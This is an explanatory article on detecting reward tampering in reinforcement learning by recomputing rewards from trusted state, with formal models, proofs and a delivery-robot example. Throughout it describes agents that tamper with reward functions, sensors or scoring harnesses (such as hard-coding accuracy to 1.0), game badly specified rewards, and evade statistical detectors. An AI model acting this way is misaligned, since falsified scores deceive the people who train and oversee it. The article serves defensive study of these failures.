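# Detecting reward tampering by recomputing the reward from trusted state

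## Logged reward, recomputed reward and intended reward

Recomputing the reward is a way to check whether a person or the AI system itself has altered the rewards used to train or score that system. The defender, who runs the check, keeps a record of what the system did, applies the scoring rule to that record again, and compares the result with the logged reward. The method is used mainly in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It works equally well on benchmarks and exams, where a program scores the system but the score is not used for training.

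### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a learner called the agent acts in an environment one time step at a time. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, which describes everything that affects what can happen next. The agent chooses an action $a_t$, the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards over a run. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. This setup is known as a Markov decision process (MDP), where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

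The reward function, $R$, is the rule that assigns a number to what happened. Take a delivery robot that has to carry a parcel down a corridor to a dock. Its reward function is

$$R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \begin{cases} +10 & \text{if } s_{t+1} \text{ is the dock} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the run ends at the dock. An honest five-step run therefore logs −1, −1, −1, −1, +10, for a total of 6. A seven-step run totals 4, which gives the robot a reason to hurry.

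### The path of a reward

Textbook accounts of reinforcement learning assume that the reward the agent observes always matches the true one. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls this the secure feedback assumption. In a real system, however, the reward is a number that software computes, stores and passes on.

The robot's final +10 is the reward for rolling from the last corridor square onto the dock. A position sensor registers the move, and software records the square before, the motor command and the square after. The evaluator, the code that turns such a record into a reward, returns +10. Another program writes +10 to a log. Later the training program reads the log and updates the policy.

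Whatever the robot does is what happened, even if its designers dislike it, so false data can first enter at the sensor. The sensor may be faulty, an outsider may interfere with its signal, or the robot may have learned to cause the fault. Anyone who can write to the file can alter the record, and that may include an agent whose tools give it file access. Anyone who can change the evaluator's source code or settings can likewise alter the evaluator. The designers also change it for legitimate reasons, and old rewards may then no longer match the current code.

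A program can tamper with the logged reward without touching the evaluator. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, study programs that rewrite their own harness, the code that runs, scores and stores their successive versions. In their opening example, two lines in a mostly benign set of edits overwrite the measured accuracy with a fixed 1.0 just before the harness saves it to disk. They sort such edits by the function that fails: execution, evaluation, selection, recording, or propagation into later versions. Propagation matters because a harness that keeps the "best" version may pass the benefits of a false score on to that version's descendants.

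The reward can also change between storage and the learner. Kumar and colleagues simulated this physically, in a world where the reward is the distance between two blocks along one axis and the agent can push the blocks. Pushing one block corrupts the stored value temporarily, while pushing the other corrupts it permanently. The logged reward must therefore be the value that training actually uses, because an unaltered archive copy doesn't show whether the number changed on its way to the learner.

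### Three rewards for one event

Write $x_t = (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ for what really happened at step $t$, and $\hat{x}_t$ for the defender's record of it. Three numbers now compete for the name "reward":

- the logged reward $r^{\mathrm{log}}_t$, the value that reaches the training data or the scoreboard;
- the recomputed reward $r^{\mathrm{re}}_t = R(\hat{x}_t)$, the value that the defender gets by applying a separate copy of the reward function to the record;
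- the intended reward $r^{\mathrm{int}}_t$, the value that the designers would assign if they judged the event correctly.

The intended reward is the awkward one, because usually nobody has written it down.

Any two of the logged, recomputed and intended rewards can differ. Suppose someone changes the logged reward at step three, in mid-corridor, from −1 to +10. The recomputed and intended rewards are still −1. Now suppose the robot drops its parcel and reaches the dock without it. The reward function gives +10 for reaching the dock, so the logged and recomputed rewards are both +10, but the designers wanted a delivery and would have given −1. If a supervisor notices the missing parcel and corrects the log to −1 by hand, the logged and intended rewards match, but the recomputed reward is still +10.

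For a recomputation check, tampering is any change by an agent or an outsider that makes the logged reward differ from the reward function applied to what happened, so that $r^{\mathrm{log}}_t \neq R(x_t)$. Even the supervisor has tampered under this definition, which does not depend on motive or on the quality of the reward function.

Adding and subtracting the same terms splits the total error of a logged reward into parts:

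$$r^{\mathrm{log}}_t - r^{\mathrm{int}}_t = \big[r^{\mathrm{log}}_t - R(\hat{x}_t)\big] + \big[R(\hat{x}_t) - R(x_t)\big] + \big[R(x_t) - r^{\mathrm{int}}_t\big]$$

The defender can calculate only the first bracket, which compares the logged reward with the recomputed reward. The middle bracket is the error caused by a false record. It is zero if the defender has trusted state, meaning an accurate record of the events that determine the reward, which the adversary cannot alter. The final bracket is the difference between the rule the designers wrote and the judgement they would have made, which recomputing cannot reduce.

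### Poisoning, tampering and bad specification

Research on reward poisoning assumes an adversary outside the system. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who changes the reward $r_t$ to $r_t + \delta_t$ at each step to make the agent learn a harmful policy. They derive one bound on the size of $\delta_t$ below which the attack is infeasible, and another above which it is feasible. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same setup, in which the environment produces the true reward and next state, the adversary perturbs the reward, and the agent receives the perturbed reward and the true next state.

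Uncorrupted states are a common assumption in this literature. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), for example, the learner also observes the real transitions but receives altered rewards. Recomputation is easiest in this case because the information needed to rebuild the reward is intact. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) instead allows both the reward and the observed next state to be corrupted, each with its own probability, and a corrupted value can be arbitrary. A defender who recomputes the reward from those observed states may get a wrong answer even if the reward function is correct.

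The defender also needs the true reward function. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the victim learns offline from a poisoned reward function and does not know the true one, so it cannot recompute the true reward. A reward can also be wrong without an attacker, and the check uses the same arithmetic in either case. For example, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) models a true reward of 0 or 1 that the learner sees only through a channel that randomly corrupts it.

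When an agent corrupts its own reward, it matters which part of the system it changes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. It illustrates the first with a grid world in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want a reward of +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, but a floor tile sets each value, and stepping on the tile flips the value's sign. An optimal standard agent sets both values to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the reward is then 2, while the designers' rule gives 0.

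Input tampering gives the reward function false information without changing its code. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the reward function from the mapping that turns the state of the world into the function's input bits. The distinction matters a good deal for recomputation because anyone can rerun the reward function on any string of bits, but nobody can rerun the mapping at will, since its input is the world itself.

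An agent can exploit a badly specified reward without interfering with it. In a boat-racing game that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described in 2016, an agent circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and lost every race, yet its score was correct under the game's rules. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) classifies such cases as reward hacking, which it defines as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. It divides them into flawed reward signals and environments with too few constraints, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classifies cases by the part of the system the policy exploits, and its environment level includes rewritten tests, reward tampering and exploits of logs. Reward hacking is therefore a wider term than reward tampering, from which Everitt and colleagues exclude the mere gaming of a reward function.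 They class input tampering as a special kind of gaming in which false input makes the function return the wrong reward.

The robot example can illustrate all of these. In every row below, the logged reward is +10 for a step the designers would have given −1.

| Cause of the +10 | Logged | Recomputed | $R$ applied to the true event | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider adds 11 to the reward | +10 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
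| The robot changes the evaluator to pay +10 everywhere | +10 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| The robot fools the position sensor; the defender's record comes from a separate, honest sensor | +10 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| The robot fools the position sensor; the defender's record comes from that same sensor | +10 | +10 | −1 | −1 |
| The robot docks without its parcel | +10 | +10 | +10 | −1 |

Comparing the logged and recomputed columns detects the outsider, the altered evaluator, and the fooled sensor with an accurate one beside it, but does not show which of them caused the mismatch. If both calculations use the same fooled sensor, the two numbers agree and both are wrong. This is shared corruption, meaning corruption that enters both rewards equally and so cancels out of their difference. The missing parcel also produces no mismatch, but there the log and the record are both accurate and the fault is in the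 rule.

### The corrupt reward decision process

The standard formal model of a reward that comes apart from the truth is due to Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. A corrupt reward MDP is a tuple

$$\mu = \langle S, A, \mathcal{R}, T, \dot{R}, C \rangle$$

Here $S$, $A$ and $\mathcal{R}$ are finite sets of states, actions and rewards, $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of moving to state $s'$, and $\dot{R}$ is the true reward function. The new ingredient is the corruption function $C$, which takes a state and a true reward and returns an observed reward:

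$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big)$$

The agent learns from $\hat{R}$, and the researcher judges it by $\dot{R}$. In an uncorrupted state, $C_s$ returns the true reward unchanged. In the paper's example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, $C_s$ maps every true reward to 1, the maximum.

The delivery robot needs two adjustments to fit this model. First, the model keeps rewards between 0 and 1 for simplicity, so −1 becomes 0 and +10 becomes 1. Second, the model attaches rewards to states, whereas the robot earns its +10 for a step. According to a footnote in the longer version of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, a larger state space can represent rewards on actions or transitions. For instance, "has just arrived at the dock" can be a separate state.

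The model makes fewer distinctions than the three rewards above. Its true reward $\dot{R}$ is what the designers want, so in the boat race $\dot{R}$ is 0 on the lagoon loop, even though the game's scoring code worked correctly. $\dot{R}$ therefore corresponds to the intended reward and $\hat{R}$ to the logged reward, and the model has no separate term for the reward function as written. A single $C$ covers bad specification, false sensors and edited logs. This suits the paper's purpose, which was to study what an agent can learn from corrupt rewards. A defender who has $R$ can distinguish some of these causes, and so needs the finer division.

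$C$ can also depend only on the current state and the true reward. The adaptive attacker of Zhang and colleagues chooses $\delta_t$ based on how far the agent's learning has progressed, so the model covers that attacker only if the state includes the agent's internal state. Kumar and colleagues generalise the model differently, with a corrupt feedback MDP that allows corruption in anything the agent learns from, including demonstrations and advice. It also separates the reward that defines the task from the feedback that the agent's designer chooses to supply.

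### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well any check performs. The detection rate is the share of tampered rewards that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of untampered rewards that it flags:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{tampered and flagged}}{\text{all tampered}}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{untampered and flagged}}{\text{all untampered}}$$

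Neither the detection rate nor the false positive rate is useful alone, since a check that flags everything detects all tampering. Wang and colleagues planted matched pairs of tampered and benign edits in real harness changes and asked language models to find the tampered lines. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model they had trained for the job, came close to flagging everything. It caught 83.4% of the tampering but also flagged 81.2% of the benign edits. Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged only 0.2% of the benign edits but caught just 24.8% of the tampering. Claude Opus 5 did far better than either, catching 84.2% of the tampering and flagging 9.4% of the benign edits.

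Even if a check on rewards matched those last figures, which are for code edits, it would raise many false alarms on a long log. If 100 of 10,000 logged rewards were false, the check would flag about 84 of them and about 930 of the honest rewards, so about eleven in twelve flags would be mistaken. When tampering is rare, whether the check is usable depends largely on its false-alarm rate.

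## Why the logged values alone cannot guarantee detection

A defender without trusted state cannot reliably recompute rewards and must look for signs of tampering in the log itself. Some defenders see only the reward values, for instance when an outside training service reports a score for each step and keeps everything else private. Others also see the logged states and actions but don't know the reward function. Both can run useful checks, but they can't be sure of catching tampering, because some altered logs are identical to honest logs from a different task.

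### What the reward values reveal

The simplest check is whether a logged reward is within the possible range. The delivery robot can earn only −1 or +10, so a logged reward of 50 is false whatever the robot did. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) shows that such checks can stop some attacks. It studies adversaries who interfere with training so that the agent later misbehaves whenever a chosen trigger appears. Earlier attacks of this kind used rewards far outside the environment's natural limits and failed against a learner that enforced those limits. The paper's new attack keeps every reward within the limits and also manipulates other training data. It succeeded 100% of the time in several environments and barely affected the agent's ordinary performance.

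A defender can also compare the mean, spread or shape of the rewards with those of earlier runs. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes a detector that uses an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that treats a data point as anomalous if a few random splits separate it from the rest. The detector's inputs include the rewards' mean, variance, skewness, kurtosis, autocorrelation and trend, and the number of sudden jumps. The alarm threshold is the 90th percentile of the anomaly scores on the training data, so about a tenth of that data would set off the alarm. If the training data is untampered, about a tenth of similar untampered logs would too. But the detector should also flag crude tampering, such as a large bonus on every step.

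Now suppose an adversary swaps the second and fifth rewards of the robot's honest five-step run:

| Step | Move | Honest log | Reordered log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | square 1 to square 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | square 2 to square 3 | −1 | +10 |
| 3 | square 3 to square 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | square 4 to square 5 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | square 5 to the dock | +10 | −1 |

Both logs contain four rewards of −1 and one of +10, so they have the same histogram, range, sum (6), mean (1.2) and variance (19.36). No test that ignores order can tell them apart, but recomputing the reward for each step would flag steps 2 and 5.

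A test that uses order might do better. A straight line fitted to the honest log rises by 2.2 per step, while one fitted to the reordered log falls by 1.1. The Isolation Forest, which has the trend among its inputs, could detect this difference if it had been trained on honest deliveries, where the big reward comes last. But knowing that the big reward comes last is already knowing part of the reward function. If the designers had wanted the robot to reach a checkpoint on square 3, −1, +10, −1, −1, −1 would be the honest log.

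Misplaced rewards can do serious damage even when every value is genuine. In *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022) study an adversary who can delay a reward by a limited number of steps or drop it, but cannot change its value. In the Atari games Pong and Breakout, even simple delay strategies were highly effective at ruining what the agent learned. Steering the agent towards particular actions was harder, but still worked well. They then added secure time stamps that prevent rewards from arriving out of order, and the attacks remained nearly as effective. A range check would not detect these attacks, and a histogram could reveal at most that some rewards are missing.

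*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) measures how weak value-based tests can be for image generators. The reward model learns from pairs of images, each labeled with the better one, and the adversary poisons some of the pairs. The paper tests one detector that uses the preferred image's reward and another that uses the difference between the two images' rewards. Their AUROCs are 0.657 and 0.670. (AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Those figures suggest some skill, but at a 5% false-alarm rate, the detectors caught only 8.6% and 4.5% of the poisoned pairs, compared with 5% for flagging pairs at random.

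### What states and actions add

If the log includes states and actions, a defender can compare the rewards for repeated events. A deterministic reward function always gives the same move the same reward. Suppose an adversary reorders the rewards in one of the robot's runs and leaves the other runs alone. The move from square 2 to square 3 then earns +10 in one run and −1 in the rest, so at least one of those values must be false. The defender can detect this contradiction without knowing the reward function, but cannot tell from it alone which value to believe.

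Random rewards call for a statistical version of this check. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, develop one for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among $N$ options, called arms. Each arm pays random rewards from its own fixed distribution, and the adversary alters them to make the learner settle on an inferior arm. After $n$ pulls of an arm, the average of its honest rewards should lie within

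$$h_n = \sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\Big(\ln\frac{N n^2}{\delta} + \ln\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)}$$

of the arm's true mean. Here $\sigma$ limits the spread of the rewards, and $\delta$ is the probability of a false alarm that the defender will accept. The learner draws an interval of this half-width around each running average and raises an alarm if the intervals for any arm have no point in common, since no single mean then fits the data. In the absence of an attack, the probability of any alarm over the whole run is at most $\delta$.

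This test tends to catch existing attacks because they push the rewards of the other arms below those of the target arm, and the drop shows up in the running averages. For two standard bandit algorithms, UCB1 and ε-greedy, Wang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability of catching any attack that reliably succeeds and changes the rewards little in total. The bound comes close to 1 when the first arm the learner pulls is far better than the target.

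They also construct attacks that evade the test. Whether these attacks succeed against UCB1 and ε-greedy depends on the environment and on the reward from the first arm pulled, but they almost always succeed against some randomised algorithms. The test detects changes in the distribution of an arm's rewards, so an adversary can evade it by subtracting the same amount from every reward, starting with the first pull, because the altered rewards still fit a single distribution.

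The robot's log has the same weakness. Suppose the adversary stops altering single runs and replaces every reward, in every run, according to a substitute rule:

$$R'(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \begin{cases} +10 & \text{if } s_{t+1} \text{ is square 3} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A five-step run straight to the dock again logs −1, +10, −1, −1, −1, but now all runs are consistent with one another. A defender who tried to infer the reward function from the log would get $R'$, at least for the logged moves, and every logged reward would match it.

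Training on $R'$ would stop the delivery robot from doing its job. Runs end at the dock, so the robot would get more reward by shuttling in and out of square 3, gaining 9 every two steps. But $R'$ is a sensible reward function for a robot meant to patrol square 3. If the designers had wanted a patrol robot and chosen $R'$ themselves, the log would be exactly the same, even though nobody had tampered with the reward.

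### Two worlds with the same log

*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this argument for language model training. It compares two rewards for the same answer. The observed reward is computed from the representation that the deployed system feeds to its reward model, and the canonical reward is computed from the answer after conversion to ordinary text in a standard format. An attack makes the observed reward higher than the canonical one. Part (i) of Theorem 3.1 covers a detector with access only to the observed reward. For any probability distribution $P$ of observed rewards and any amount $B > 0$, there is a clean model and an attacked model that both produce observed rewards with distribution $P$, although the canonical reward is lower by $B$ in the attacked model.

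The proof is a construction. Draw a number $Y$ from $P$, and define the two models as follows:

- in the clean model, the observed reward is $Y$ and the canonical reward is $Y$;
- in the attacked model, the observed reward is $Y$ and the canonical reward is $Y - B$.

Let $D(Y) = 1$ if the detector flags the reward and 0 if it doesn't. The detector receives $Y$ in both models, so its probability of raising a flag is the same in both. In the attacked model every reward is false, and that probability is the detection rate. In the clean model every reward is honest, and the same probability is the false-alarm rate. Therefore

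$$\text{detection rate} = \Pr[D(Y) = 1] = \text{false-alarm rate}.$$

A detector that depends only on $Y$ has the same probability of raising a flag in the clean and attacked models. If it never raises a false alarm in the clean model, it therefore catches nothing in the attacked one, and if it catches everything in the attacked model, it flags every reward in the clean one. Adding randomness to the detector doesn't change this. Tian and colleagues point out that clipping the rewards, taking medians or normalising them doesn't help either, because the result still depends only on $Y$.

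The argument also holds when $Y$ is an entire log of states, actions and rewards, all visible to the defender. In the robot's case, the designers in the clean world chose $R'$. In the attacked world, they chose $R$ and an adversary replaced it with $R'$. The robot learns from the logged rewards, so it behaves the same way in both worlds and produces logs with the same distribution.

The theorem doesn't make every detector useless against every attack. Its attacked model exactly reproduces the rewards of the clean one, and a real attacker may lack the skill or access to do that. A defender who already knows the distribution of honest rewards can also rule out many clean worlds. The theorem does rule out a guarantee that holds without such knowledge. (Part (ii) of the theorem concerns a change that affects all the available scores equally, which is a form of shared corruption.)

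### The impossibility theorem for learning

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* contains a related result about regret, the difference between the true reward an agent collects and the true reward of an optimal agent that knows the environment. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy, so no way of learning from the observed rewards can reduce the worst case by more than a factor of two.

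The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which good and bad change places. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the mirror image has

$$\dot{R}^-(s) = 1 - \dot{R}(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x).$$

The observed rewards are the same in both environments, because

$$C^-_s\big(\dot{R}^-(s)\big) = C_s\big(1 - (1 - \dot{R}(s))\big) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big).$$

The agent therefore behaves identically in both. If its expected true reward over $t$ steps is $G$ in the original, it is $t - G$ in the mirror image. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can achieve in the original. The agent's regret is then $M - G$ in the original and $(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$ in the mirror image. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so one of them must be at least $(M - m)/2$. No policy's regret can exceed $M - m$, and choosing the environment that maximizes $M - m$ gives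 the theorem.

When a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, the robot observes a high reward for standing there. The observed rewards alone are not enough to tell whether that reward is false or whether the false one is the reward for baking cakes instead.

Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough either. The paper considers one agent that maximises observed reward and another that treats observed rewards as evidence about the true ones. Even when only a few states are corrupt, good rewards are plentiful, and an agent can reach any state and stay there, both agents can have an average regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states at risk of corruption. When $n$ is 100, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

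### Assumptions that make detection possible

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other observation can contradict a corrupt reward. If the agent can also learn about a state's reward from elsewhere, it can sometimes work out the true reward. Suppose at most one of two states is corrupt, and the agent observes rewards of 0 for the first and 1 for the second. If it observes each reward only from the state itself, the true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). If it observes the pair (0, 1) from both states, at least one of these observations must be uncorrupted, so the true rewards are (0, 1).

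More generally, the paper proves that an agent can learn the true reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state, which the designers know to be uncorrupted, or from more than $2q$ states, of which at most $q$ are corrupt, so that it can take a majority vote. The agent must also be able to reach the states from which it makes these observations. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets these conditions only when there is no corruption. Careful evaluation by a supervisor while the agent is back in the laboratory can meet them, because the laboratory can serve as a safe state. Meeting the conditions when rewards may be corrupt therefore requires information from outside the ordinary reward log.

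In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) avoid the theorem's conclusion without needing a safe source, by assuming that true rewards vary smoothly. They require that $|R(x) - R(y)| \le d(x, y)$ for a distance $d$ between states, so nearby states have similar true rewards. They also require each corrupt state to violate this condition against the clean states more severely than any clean state violates it against all states. Their algorithm removes states in order of how severely they violate the condition, starting with the worst, and stops when the next state no longer conflicts with those that remain. They prove that it finds exactly the corrupt states under these assumptions.

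They tested an online version of the algorithm in two small grid worlds where true rewards rise from 6 to 10 towards a goal and a few corrupt cells show 11. An agent that learned from the corrupt rewards earned an average true reward of 48. The agent with their algorithm earned 64, the same as an agent that saw the true rewards, but it needed 1.81 times as many training episodes in one grid and 2.08 times as many in the other.

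The delivery robot shows why the assumption matters. Its reward jumps from −1 to +10 at the dock, so the honest reward there looks like a corrupt spike if distance means the number of squares between two positions. The designers could avoid this by defining distance so that the dock is far from every other square, but only if they knew in advance that the dock was special. Mancuso and colleagues acknowledge that the distance and the reward function depend closely on each other.

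A defender can make assumptions about the attacker instead. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the attacker changes the rewards only as much as needed to make a chosen policy optimal by a certain margin. This narrows down which true reward functions could have produced the poisoned one. If the defender knows the margin, it can choose a policy whose score under the true rewards is guaranteed to be at least its score under the poisoned rewards. This limits the damage but doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the rewards. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who makes larger changes than necessary.

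### When poisoning is too expensive

Some environments are hard to exploit even if the defender detects nothing. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (April 2026) gives an exact test for whether a linear MDP is attackable. In a linear MDP, rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of features of the state and action. The paper calls an environment attackable if an attacker can make the learner follow a target policy in almost all of $T$ episodes while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than $T$.

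An attack can succeed with little tampering by leaving the rewards for the target policy's actions alone and altering the rewards for other actions. Once the learner adopts the target policy, the attacker has almost nothing left to alter. Solving an optimisation problem gives $\epsilon^*$, the largest margin by which such changes can make the target policy's actions better than all alternatives in the states it visits. The environment is attackable if and only if $\epsilon^* > 0$. Otherwise, a successful attack must change the rewards by a total amount proportional to $T$, even against a standard learner with no special defences.

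The features can make an attack infeasible. For example, if another action has the same features as the target policy's action, any change to the reward of one also changes the reward of the other, so the attacker can't create a margin between them. When every state and action has a separate feature and the attacker can change each reward only by a limited amount, the test gives the same threshold that Zhang and colleagues found for their attacker.

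In experiments with learned linear versions of standard reinforcement learning environments, the test distinguished the versions that were easy to poison from the ones that were hard to poison. According to the paper, this result may not carry over to the original environments, which are often non-linear.

The result is of limited use to a defender who has only a log, because calculating $\epsilon^*$ requires the true reward parameters, which that defender doesn't have. A high cost also doesn't necessarily mean a high chance of detection. And someone who only wants to inflate a benchmark score doesn't need the learner to adopt any particular policy.

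### Where statistical checks help

Statistical checks are more useful when they draw on more than the reward values. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes recent work shifting towards signals inside the models, partly because a policy can exploit a minor flaw in the reward while its outputs change very little overall. For example, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far the reward model's internal representation of each answer lies from its representations of answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. The test converts this distance into a p-value, the probability of seeing an answer at least that unusual if nothing had changed, and treats answers with very small p-values as likely reward hacking.

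*Alignment Tampering* (2026) applies a similar idea to a language model that gives both biased and ordinary answers when a trigger is present. The reward model prefers the biased ones. For each prompt, the method finds the direction in the answers' internal representations that best separates high rewards from low ones, then tests whether a new set of answers forms distinct clusters along it. The test gave p-values below 0.01 on 50 prompts for the tampering model and on two for an ordinary model. Recomputing the reward wouldn't have exposed this problem, because the biased reward model would have given the same scores again.

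## How recomputation detects tampering, and why it makes no errors under its premises

A detector that uses only the log must give identical logs the same verdict, even if one is accurate and the other is false. Recomputation avoids this problem by giving the defender a second number, derived from trusted state, to compare with each logged reward.

### The algorithm

The check goes through the record one step at a time. At each step $t$, the defender

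1. reads the record $\hat{x}_t$;
2. applies the reward function to get the recomputed reward, $r^{\mathrm{re}}_t = R(\hat{x}_t)$;
3. subtracts it from the logged reward to get the residual, $d_t = r^{\mathrm{log}}_t - r^{\mathrm{re}}_t$;
4. flags the step if $d_t \neq 0$.

Here is the check applied to the delivery robot's reordered log, which has the same histogram, total and variance as the honest one:

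| Step | Recorded move | Logged | Recomputed | Residual | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | square 1 to square 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | no |
| 2 | square 2 to square 3 | +10 | −1 | +11 | yes |
| 3 | square 3 to square 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | no |
| 4 | square 4 to square 5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | no |
| 5 | square 5 to the dock | −1 | +10 | −11 | yes |

The check flags steps 2 and 5 and leaves the others alone. The residuals also give the size and direction of each change.

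The defender goes through the record rather than the log, because an adversary may delete log entries. Five recorded steps should have five logged rewards. If a reward is missing, the check treats it as unequal to any number and flags the step. It also flags any logged reward that has no recorded step.

The defender has to rerun only the reward function. The robot doesn't have to repeat its journey, and the defender doesn't need the robot's policy or a simulation of the corridor.

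### The five premises and the proof

The check makes no errors if five premises hold:

1. The record is true: every entry matches what happened.
2. The record is complete: it contains everything the reward depends on.
3. The defender's reward code is the authorized code, and it runs intact.
4. The comparison is exact: it treats two rewards as equal if they are equal, and as different if they are not.
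5. The check covers every step.

To prove this, take any step $t$. Since the record is true and complete, it gives the reward code the same relevant information as the event itself. Since the code is authorized and intact, it returns the correct value for that information. Therefore

$$r^{\mathrm{re}}_t = R(\hat{x}_t) = R(x_t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_t = r^{\mathrm{log}}_t - R(x_t).$$

Tampering means that $r^{\mathrm{log}}_t \neq R(x_t)$. If someone has tampered with the reward, the residual is therefore not zero, and an exact comparison flags it. If nobody has, the residual is zero and the check raises no flag. Since the check covers every step, it flags all the tampered rewards and none of the others:

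$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{all tampered}}{\text{all tampered}} = 1, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{0}{\text{all untampered}} = 0.$$

(Each rate has a meaning only if the log contains at least one reward of that kind.)

The record must also include any random inputs. If the designers toss a coin to decide whether the robot gets a bonus, the record must include the result. Otherwise, the defender would have to toss again and might get a different result.

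The premises are slightly stronger than the proof needs. The proof uses the first three only to show that the recomputed reward equals $R(x_t)$, and an inaccurate record can sometimes give the right reward. For example, a record that confuses square 2 with square 3 still gives the right reward, because a move to either square earns −1.

### A similar guarantee for whole computers

Computer scientists have proved similar results for entire machines. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a network in which every computer logs its inputs and outputs. Each computer also sends the others signed fingerprints of its log, so it can't rewrite the log later without leaving evidence. Other computers, acting as witnesses, feed the logged inputs into a trusted copy of the software, and any difference between its outputs and the logged ones shows that the computer is faulty.

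The paper's assumptions resemble the five premises. The software must be deterministic, the witnesses must have a correct copy of it, signatures must be impossible to forge, and every faulty computer must have at least one honest witness. If these assumptions and some others about the network hold, the system eventually detects every fault that affects an honest computer through the messages it receives, and never exposes an honest computer as faulty.

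*Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues) applies the idea to ordinary software running inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. It guarantees completeness, meaning that a full audit of a faulty machine always reports a fault, and accuracy, meaning that no audit of a correct machine ever does. These correspond to a detection rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.

Replaying a whole machine takes far more information than recomputing a reward. The delivery robot's reward function, for example, depends only on the square the robot moved to. For a full replay, the virtual machine has to log the exact point in the program at which each hardware interrupt arrives, so that the replay can repeat it. When the researchers tested their system on the multiplayer game Counterstrike, each player's compressed log grew by about 148 MB an hour.

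### What goes wrong when a premise fails

Each premise matters, because without it the check can make mistakes:

| Premise that fails | Counterexample | Error |
|---|---|---|
| True record | The robot is on square 4, but a fooled sensor puts it at the dock in both the evaluator's data and the record. Both rewards are +10. | Miss |
| True record | The robot reaches the dock and honestly earns +10, but the defender's own sensor fails to register the arrival. | False alarm |
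| Complete record | The designers now pay +10 only if the parcel is aboard. The record omits the parcel, so the defender's code assumes it is there. When the robot arrives without it, the code flags an honest −1 and accepts a false +10. | Both |
| Authorized, intact code | An adversary installs the same false reward rule in the evaluator and in the defender's copy. | Miss |
| Authorized, intact code | The designers change the reward for an ordinary step from −1 to −2, but the defender still uses the old rule. | False alarm |
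| Exact comparison | Two programs add 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in different orders. Rounding gives 0.6000000000000001 in one and 0.6 in the other. | False alarm |
| Exact comparison | To allow for rounding, the defender ignores residuals below 0.01, and an adversary adds 0.005 to a reward. | Miss |
| Every step checked | The defender checks only the odd-numbered steps, and an adversary changes step 2. | Miss |

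Of these failures, only skipping steps can't cause a false alarm, because the detector never flags a step it doesn't check. Spot checks on virtual machines work the same way. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that an auditor who inspects only parts of a log may miss a fault but will never accuse a correct machine.

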